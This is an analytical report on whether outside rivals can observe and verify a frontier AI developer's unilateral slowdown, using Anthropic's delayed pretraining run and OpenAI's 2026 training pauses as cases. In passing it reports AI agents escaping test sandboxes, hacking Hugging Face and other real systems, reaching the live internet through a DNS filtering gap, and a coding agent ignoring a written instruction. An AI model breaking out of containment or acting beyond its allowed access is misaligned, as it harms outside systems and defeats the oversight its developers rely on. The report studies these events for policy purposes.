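# Whether Rivals Can Observe and Verify a Unilateral Slowdown in Frontier AI Development

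## What a slowdown is and what outsiders would need to see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In a unilateral slowdown, one developer or state deliberately slows that work without an agreement that others will do the same. A few companies do most of the work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and several competitors in China. For years the calls to slow down came mainly from outside these companies, but in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

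A slowdown does not require AI development to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies must take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. An observer who looks only for a complete stop will miss this kind of slowdown.

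The observers who matter most are rival laboratories and states, which will not respond to restraint they do not recognize. Amodei said in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay of a few months can therefore change who leads. States also watch foreign companies and may treat a company's conduct as its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military authors who consistently treat Google DeepMind's abilities as a measure of American state power.

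### How developers make a frontier model

A developer needs compute, meaning chips and the operations they perform, for training, experiments and finished products. It also collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. It then pretrains the model, which learns general patterns from that data in the first and usually the largest training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some developers own those chips and others rent them.

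In post-training, developers refine the pretrained model. One common method is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that developers want and penalizes those they do not. Post-training needs less compute but more human labor than pretraining, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters and a chat interface, and deploy it. Internal deployment is use within the company that built the model. Release to customers or the public may follow soon afterwards, much later or never. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, also uses compute, whether the requests come from inside or outside the company.

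The stages overlap, because developers go on improving a model after its release, often by further fine-tuning, without repeating the pretraining run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A developer that postpones its next pretraining run can therefore still improve its models in these other ways.

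### Four ways to slow down

A developer can buy less compute, train later or less, use AI less in its own research, or release later.

Buying less compute takes effect slowly, because the chips a company orders this year will be used for training runs in later years. It is also the hardest of the four to hide. Listed companies publish their capital expenditure (capex), which is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, and anyone can photograph a building as large as a data center from above. But outsiders can't easily tell what the spending is for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a cut may only mean that a company expects fewer customers. A company can also keep building data centers while it holds back its next training run.

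A decision to postpone or shrink a training run takes effect at once and leaves hardly any trace at first. Only the company knows the planned start date. It can move the reserved chips to experiments or customer requests the same day, and the data center may look as busy as before. Outsiders notice months later, if at all, when an expected model fails to appear. Cuts in post-training are even harder to detect because post-training is smaller and has no single start or finish.

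Using AI less in one's own research leaves the fewest traces. Laboratories now rely on their models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a laboratory restricted such use, for instance by barring its newest model from work on its successor for some weeks, its products, invoices and buildings would look the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internal use as a particular blind spot because outsiders neither use nor understand the systems that companies run only internally.

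A late release is the easiest kind of slowdown to see, but it gives outsiders little information about development. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) on April 7, 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks. Everyone could see that the public did not have the model, but Anthropic had already trained it, and a model that customers cannot use can still help its builder. Holding a model back may even speed up research, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead.

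A developer can therefore slow one of these activities while speeding up another. The WPXI story that reported Anthropic moving a pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 also carried an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A claim that a company "has slowed down" means little unless the company says which of the four activities it has cut.

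### Observing, verifying and interpreting

Observing a slowdown means noticing signs of one, such as a long gap between models. Verifying it means confirming a specific claim about it with evidence that the claimant cannot easily fake. Interpreting it means judging the motive and how long the slowdown will last. An outsider can do any one of these without the others. For example, a rival may be certain that a model is late without knowing why, or may understand a competitor's motives well but be unable to prove that a particular training run has not begun.

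Outsiders can verify a slowdown only if the claim is precise enough to be proved false. Evidence could refute "we will start no training run on more than 20,000 chips before January 15", because it specifies an activity, a size and a date, but "we are taking more care" is too vague to refute. Even with a precise claim, it is hard to prove that something did not happen. Patell and Guest face the same difficulty in asking how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. (Their "restraint" concerns how a state uses AI, not how fast it develops it.) A foreign government would have to satisfy itself that the American systems it knows about are harmless to it and that no others exist. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centers might require tracking large amounts of compute within the United States. Similarly, an inspector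 checking a slowdown can visit a known data center and find no large run there, but it is harder to rule out runs at unlisted sites or on chips that the developer rents from someone else.

A rival that sees a model arrive late but cannot verify why must choose between three explanations. The first is restraint, where the developer could have gone faster and chose not to. The second is failure or shortage, where the developer wanted to go faster but could not because a training run went wrong, chips or money ran short, or a government intervened. The third is concealment, where the work continues at full pace in secret.

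Government intervention belongs with failure and shortage because the developer did not choose it. It was a source of confusion in 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials judged its abilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. A foreign competitor that mistook these delays for voluntary caution would have misjudged both their motive and their duration, since officials had a large say in when they ended.

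A rival has reason to respond differently to each reading. It might match restraint, use a shortage to get ahead before the other side recovers, or hurry if it suspects concealment. More than one reading can also be true. A laboratory that is short of chips may also sincerely worry about safety, and may then present an unavoidable delay as caution.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

An announcement from the developer would not show which reading is correct, because all three kinds of developer would claim to be holding back. The restrained one would say it because it is true, the one whose run had failed would rather look prudent than incompetent, and the one with a secret run would want its rivals to relax. Theorists call such costless statements cheap talk. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains that a person cannot credibly convey private information when others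 know she has an incentive to bluff. Dewey Murdick, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, told Axios (2023) that if "Trust me" costs an AI company nothing, "then that's a problem."

Such talk has already divided listeners. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was using safety warnings to bend regulation in his company's favor. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, heard the same warnings and concluded that Clark and Amodei were not faking. The theory paper *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls these two difficulties "fakeability", which is how hard it is to send a signal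 without performing the action it stands for, and "contextuality", which is how the same signal can mean different things from different perspectives.

A costly signal is a statement or act that would leave an insincere party worse off, so rivals can learn something from it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea to AI. It distinguished four kinds of costly signal using Quek's classification, which is based on whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The last column of the table extends the idea to a slowdown.

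| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example in *Decoding Intentions* | A slowdown version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | A public promise to start no large run before a stated date |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities | Scrapping a half-finished training run |
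| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting tools for chip use in data centers | Paying for outside inspection every year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can examine | A deposit with a third party, which the developer gets back if it keeps its word |

*Decoding Intentions* cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The paper counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. But delay is hard to interpret as a signal, because outsiders usually cannot see what the developer could otherwise have earned or built. If the model was not ready, or the chips for the next run had not arrived, the developer lost nothing by waiting. CSET's *Summary of Decoding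 Intentions* also cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

A signal is informative when it would cost an insincere developer more than that developer would gain from being believed, while a sincere developer still finds its own cost worth bearing. Sunk and installment costs fall on both alike, and Patell and Guest are pessimistic about them. In the case they study, an aggressive state gains more from other states' trust than a restrained one does, so it will accept any fixed cost that the restrained state would accept. Tied hands and reducible costs look better, because the burden falls on whoever breaks the promise. Patell and Guest still doubt that damage to a country's reputation could outweigh the gain from lasting dominance over other states. A lead of a few months over a competing laboratory is worth much less, so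 ordinary penalties may matter more there.

But a penalty for breaking a promise works only if someone finds out. If the penalty is *P* and the chance of detection is *d*, the expected penalty for an insincere developer is *d* × *P*. If the penalty is 100 and the gain from bluffing is 30, bluffing is worthwhile at a 10% chance of detection, when the expected penalty is 10, but not at a 50% chance, when it is 50. Verification is therefore part of what makes a public promise risky for an insincere developer. Amodei's essay similarly calls embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

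Quek's controlled experiments offer modest but suggestive evidence on how believable people find each of the four kinds. High costs improved credibility for all four. Low costs did no better than no cost for tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. His theory grew out of threats between states, so the result may not carry over to AI laboratories. If it does, a small sacrifice does little to make a developer more believable unless it is a reducible cost, something like a deposit.

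### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a rival from one reading to another. For each reading, multiply its prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence if that reading were true, then divide by the sum of these products over all the readings:

P(reading | evidence) = P(reading) × P(evidence | reading) ÷ sum of the same product for every reading

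Suppose, for illustration, that a rival starts with a probability of 20% for restraint, 50% for failure or shortage and 30% for concealment. Six months then pass without a release. If such a gap is equally likely under all three explanations, the probabilities stay the same, and the rival has learned nothing about which one is true.

Now an inspector reports that no large training run is under way. The likelihood of this finding is 0.95 for a restrained developer. It is 0.6 for a developer in trouble, since some would be repeating a failed run, and 0.05 for a developer with a secret run, which is the chance that the inspector misses it.

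| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the finding | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 38% |
| Failure or shortage | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 59% |
| Concealment | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 3% |

The inspector has nearly ruled out concealment but still does not know the motive. Failure or shortage remains the most probable explanation, because the finding fits a company without working chips almost as well as it fits a cautious one.

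The result depends heavily on the 0.05 in the last row. An inspector who could visit only the sites on the developer's own list might miss a secret run half the time. Raising the likelihood to 0.5 changes the revised probabilities to 30%, 47% and 23%, so concealment remains a real possibility. Unlisted data centers and rented chips affect the calculation through this likelihood.

To learn the motive, the rival needs evidence that restraint and shortage would produce at different rates. For example, internal records might show that a run was fully prepared, on chips already in place, before managers postponed it. Suppose the likelihood of finding such records is 0.8 under restraint, 0.1 under failure or shortage, and 0.5 under concealment, where a real plan might serve as cover. Combined with the inspector's original finding, the records would raise the probability of restraint to 80%, leaving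 16% for failure or shortage and 4% for concealment. Such evidence lies in the company's internal schedules, budgets and messages, and photographs and release dates could hardly supply it.

How sure a rival must be before it slows down too depends on how it values the possible outcomes. Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. In the textbook version, played once, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even perfect proof of restraint would change nothing. Proof can matter if each side prefers a joint slowdown even to winning the race alone. For example, suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4, racing while the other side slows 3, a race between both 2, and slowing alone 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side will keep slowing, slowing is worth 4*p*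 and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage ends when the chips arrive, so a rival planning a year ahead can count only the probability of restraint toward *p*. The 38% after the inspection is too low, but the 80% after the internal records is enough. If racing while the other side slows were worth 5 instead of 3, no probability would be enough in a single round. The rivals would have to expect further rounds, in which each could respond to the other's slowing or speeding up.

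Even a well-founded belief about a developer's motives can become outdated, because its decision-makers can be replaced or change their aims. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A signal that was honest when the developer sent it can be worthless a year later, so even a rival that was once convinced would need fresh evidence periodically.

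## Anthropic's delayed pretraining run, November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining run for its next frontier model. It disclosed the delay in October among the risk factors of a share prospectus, and five weeks later Amodei announced it in an essay that news outlets around the world covered. Outsiders had no event to observe either time, only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start a run in November and would now wait until January.

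### The prospectus of October 26

A company must file a prospectus, form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's S-1 became public on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that risk factors filled about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. In one of them, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining its next base model (a model that has been through pretraining but not yet post-training) "for more than a month". It wanted the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against theft. A thief with the weights could run the model on other machines, outside Anthropic's control.

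Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a cost. It warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals that accept no such limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes that passage and reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Because customers move to new models that quickly, a late model could lose Anthropic a lot of revenue.

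Some press coverage of the delay was misleading. NDTV's headline describes Anthropic as halting its training, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a pause "before continuing the training process". Readers of either report could think that Anthropic had interrupted a run and later resumed it. But the phrases Tech Trenches quotes describe a run that had not started. If the prospectus and the essay concern the same run, as Tech Trenches assumes, the original start date was still in the future on October 26. A rival who relied on the headlines could have concluded that the slowdown had ended when it had not yet begun.

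The same news reports also said that four Anthropic models had got out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. A quick reader could easily confuse this pause with the pretraining delay, but it affected post-training and followed specific incidents, whereas Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to protect against theft.

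In October, outsiders also had reason to expect Anthropic to do little more on its own. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the filing closely and concluded that the company would bring in embedded evaluators by itself but wanted other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. He interpreted its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this.

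### The essay of November 30

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment (models behaving in line with human values and intentions) than it then had. It therefore moved pretraining back "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and no credible concern that one had occurred. WPXI reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress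 on safety by January.

Alignment is an addition here, since the press accounts of the prospectus mention only theft. Amodei also tied the delay to changes inside the company. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

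Anthropic had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays "costly".

The last step was a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* (2026) explains that the model may help with safety work during the two weeks, once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

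The waiting period concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Suppose a new model finds a faster way to train its successor. If researchers apply the discovery at once, the successor arrives sooner and they have less time to learn the limitations of the model that proposed it. If each successor does the same, the cycles keep getting shorter. A compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each cycle.

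### What an outsider could check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. This is Tech Trenches' main objection, because Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay. The dates Amodei gave are also loose enough to fit both a six-week delay, from November 20 to January 1, and a thirteen-week delay, from November 1 to January 31.

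The end of the delay is just as unclear. Anthropic will begin the run when it is satisfied, but the paragraph announcing the delay gives no test for that, so a start in January or April would be consistent with the announcement. Anthropic had used a firmer rule a few months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the pretraining run, an embedded evaluator could say whether the company had followed them.

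Anthropic is still running smaller internal experiments, according to Teknófilo. Developers use such experiments to choose the data and methods for a large run, so Anthropic may begin in January with better ones than it would have had in November. Its chips will probably also stay in use, since Anthropic has committed to paying for much of its rented computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

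The 14-day wait is even harder to check because Anthropic decides for itself which models "advance the frontier", when the training of such a model has ended, and which research counts as safety work. The last of these is the most difficult to judge, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge the line between safety and capabilities work, but he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of the jobs that used the new model. The blog compares the wait to a written instruction that one of its author's AI coding agents ignored. A technical block on capabilities jobs would be stronger and would leave a record for an evaluator to read.

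Outsiders can't count the staff who moved either. The figure of more than 100 is about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September. The move matters more if those people came from the few teams that build new models, and Anthropic is the only source for the claim that many of them did.

The public can observe only one of the steps, the hold on general releases, but it began too late to affect the autumn's products. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

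### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

Inventing the delay would still be legally risky for Anthropic. Under US securities law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For this reason Tech Trenches, otherwise hostile to Anthropic's account, accepts that the company did reschedule something.

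The October disclosure is better evidence than the November essay, even though it is shorter and got less attention. Companies list risk factors largely to protect themselves against later complaints that they hid bad news. A company therefore has a reason to mention a real postponement there, but little reason to invent one in a document that also warns that pauses may delay its revenue. In costly-signaling terms, the prospectus ties the company's hands, provided someone could find out if the statement were false.

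Finding out would be difficult, though, because "more than a month" gives no dates and no size for the run. An investor would need internal schedules to show that Anthropic had never planned to start in November, and would probably get them only well into a lawsuit, long after a rival needed to know.

Employees could reveal the truth sooner. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, Jacob Young argued that Amodei had spoken so publicly that someone inside would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover to race ahead. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought Amodei would not fake a pause unless superintelligence were only months away, because doing so would sacrifice trust in Anthropic for very little gain. The whistleblower argument is somewhat plausible, since a large secret run would involve many engineers, and the company had just moved more than 100 people on the grounds that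 safety came first.

A secret run would be a scandal that a whistleblower could report. But if Anthropic postponed a run that was not quite ready and slightly exaggerated the delay, there would be no hidden activity to expose, and employees might disagree about how firm the November date had been. The threat of whistleblowing or a lawsuit therefore protects outsiders much better against concealment than against exaggeration.

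### A natural gap or a marketing campaign

LessWrong readers first questioned whether Anthropic was exaggerating. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some new models and would now spend its time and chips on post-training anyway. Companies take breaks between pretraining runs for their largest models. If a break was already due in November, Anthropic gave up nothing by calling it a delay.

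The simplest form of this reading, that Anthropic had planned no run for that period, conflicts with the company's statement to investors that it had chosen to delay one. It is still possible that Anthropic planned a run for November but would have missed the date anyway. Axios reported that by the start of September the company had already assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security work, which may have put preparations for November behind schedule. If so, the delay was partly due to a staff shortage that Anthropic had caused by putting security first.

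In the top-voted comment under the post, RogerDearnaley replied that Anthropic was making several other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. In a natural gap between runs, a company can spare its pretraining staff, but it needs its reinforcement learning staff more than ever because post-training is then the main work. Mathur reported that the first transfers came from the reinforcement learning and inference teams as well as from pretraining. This is evidence that the delay was not just a natural gap, though it is weaker because no one outside the company has confirmed it.

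Tech Trenches offers marketing as a different explanation. Anthropic mentioned the delay as a risk before the listing and presented it as safety leadership afterwards. The blog lists earlier warnings that were also issued close to a product launch or financing event. Its author admits that he cannot prove anyone timed them, and Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that a warning could easily fall near one of these events by chance.

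Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reported, but this doesn't show that investors thought the delay would do no harm. They had known about the delay since October 26, so the price had probably taken it into account already. Funds that track MSCI's global indexes also had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out.

A better argument for the marketing explanation is that Anthropic gains from looking careful. In his essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He offers this as a reason to expect other companies to copy good practices, but it also means that a reputation for restraint has market value. That value offsets some of what Anthropic loses by announcing restraint, so a rival can infer less from the announcement.

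Some critics doubted Amodei's legislative aims more than the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that rules only for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, carried his remarks. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic was promoting a much weaker draft bill in Congress in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above a billion dollars. Amodei's essay calls for a government that can block both releases and internal training. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or may have told lawmakers and the public different things. This affects how far to trust its motives,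 but doesn't help establish whether it delayed the training run.

Anthropic's record does not give a clear answer either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

### How much time the delay adds

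Even if everything Anthropic said is true, the slowdown may be small. Lifland (2026) published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* the day after the essay. It uses estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to compare how long each measure would delay milestones such as a system that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, or one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

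| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
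| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

On this estimate, a six-week delay in the run delays dangerous capabilities by only about 5 to 7% of that time, probably because research continues and the later run benefits from what engineers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

The 14-day wait slows development more than the pretraining delay, which happens only once, because researchers lose time again with each new model and lose more as AI does more of the research. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. In two weeks with the old model, they do work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so they lose 4.7 days. They would lose seven days if the new model doubled their speed, and little more than one if it added only 10%.

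All of these figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also rests on an assumption he calls generous, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier. The effect shrinks if the company counts few of its models as doing so, or drops the experiment after one round. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it is likely to find a six-week delay too short, but it gives Anthropic more credit for the waiting period than the headlines did.

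Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" is consistent with these figures because he was measuring against one company's lead over another. If two companies are three months apart, a product that arrives six weeks late uses up half the gap. How much Anthropic loses depends on how well it can sell improved versions of its existing base models in the meantime. Lifland's measure is the relevant one for a rival who wants to know whether dangerous systems will come later. By that measure, the step that made the headlines was the smallest, and rivals could not observe the one that mattered more even if Anthropic kept to it perfectly.

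### What rivals did in the same weeks

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between the middle of October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Critics of Amodei quickly contrasted these releases with his call for a slowdown. The releases are weak evidence about Google's response, though, because Google must have pretrained the models before Anthropic's essay, and probably before its prospectus, and would have had them ready whatever it thought of the delay. If Google had postponed its next pretraining run in November, outsiders would have been no more likely to see the postponement than they were to see Anthropic's.

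OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei, titled "People must remain in control of the future". According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier company to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Outsiders therefore had even less to test than in Anthropic's case, where they at least had two months to compare. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was responding to Amodei, because both statements came out on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

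Neither company did what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had asked for after Anthropic's earlier pause. He told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough, and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's delay was more predictable than its earlier pause because the company disclosed it in advance and named the month it would end, but it was no easier to verify and covered only one company.

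Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on rivals doing the same. Its first slowdown pledge, in June, had applied only if every rival joined in, according to Tech Trenches. But rivals' conduct may still determine how long the delay lasts, which RogerDearnaley explained with rough numbers. If Anthropic's leaders think powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well when they build it quickly and 60% when somebody else does, they would see a long halt on their own as a mistake, because it would give the lead to a developer they trust less. By the same reasoning, a delay short enough to keep them level with the others would do little harm. A rival that accepts this account should believe in the six-week delay and doubt a long extension, especially after Google released four models in about five weeks.

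## OpenAI's training pauses and the model it shelved, August to September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training twice in the months before Anthropic postponed its pretraining run. Each pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models had accessed computers that should have been closed to them. Outsiders could therefore connect each pause to an incident and compare the several accounts OpenAI published.

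### From the Hugging Face attack to the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

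OpenAI gave its fullest account of the pauses on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited route for executing code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the rest one workload at a time. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

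OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, though many readers thought it was still under way. If it was over by August 18, it had begun by August 4 at the latest. A rival relying on public statements could not have responded to it while it lasted.

The public had first heard of a slowdown on August 7, when Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI was delaying Astra, its next flagship model. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. The other cause of the August slowdown was the Hugging Face attack, a break-in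 by a different model in which Astra had no part.

On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large RL run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It said it had intended the larger runs for future versions of Astra, which helps explain how Astra itself could reach customers two days after the post. But OpenAI's August and September posts don't quite agree. In August it called the large run "planned", as if it had not begun, and in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI postponed the run or interrupted it and left a partly trained model waiting.

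OpenAI interrupted post-training but did not mention pausing pretraining in either post, so it may have been able to continue pretraining its next model. Its slowdown may therefore have been the reverse of Anthropic's later one, in which Anthropic postponed a pretraining run but could continue post-training its existing models.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no figure on either. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It said this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. An inspector with access to the company's computing records could check that figure at any time. A finished two-week pause is harder to check because the inspector would have to reconstruct it from old logs.

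### The September pause and how it ended

On September 20, an OpenAI agent was learning to search for information in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped the run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

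That phrase has two possible meanings. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, OpenAI could continue any training without tools, which would normally include pretraining. If it applies only to inference, all training of the top models stopped. The press mostly chose the second meaning. An Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, described a decision "to halt development". OpenAI's statement on restarting fits the first meaning better. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1 and did not mention pretraining.

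The Tribune also quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the same restart date. Both stories rely on OpenAI's statement of October 23, so the end date is clear but no outsider has confirmed it.

The 11 days are counted from September 20, when OpenAI stopped a single training run. The Associated Press reported that the wider pause came hours after a separate OpenAI disclosure on September 25. If that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days, and OpenAI could still train its other top models during the previous five. A rival's estimate of the research time OpenAI lost would differ greatly depending on whether it used 11 days or six.

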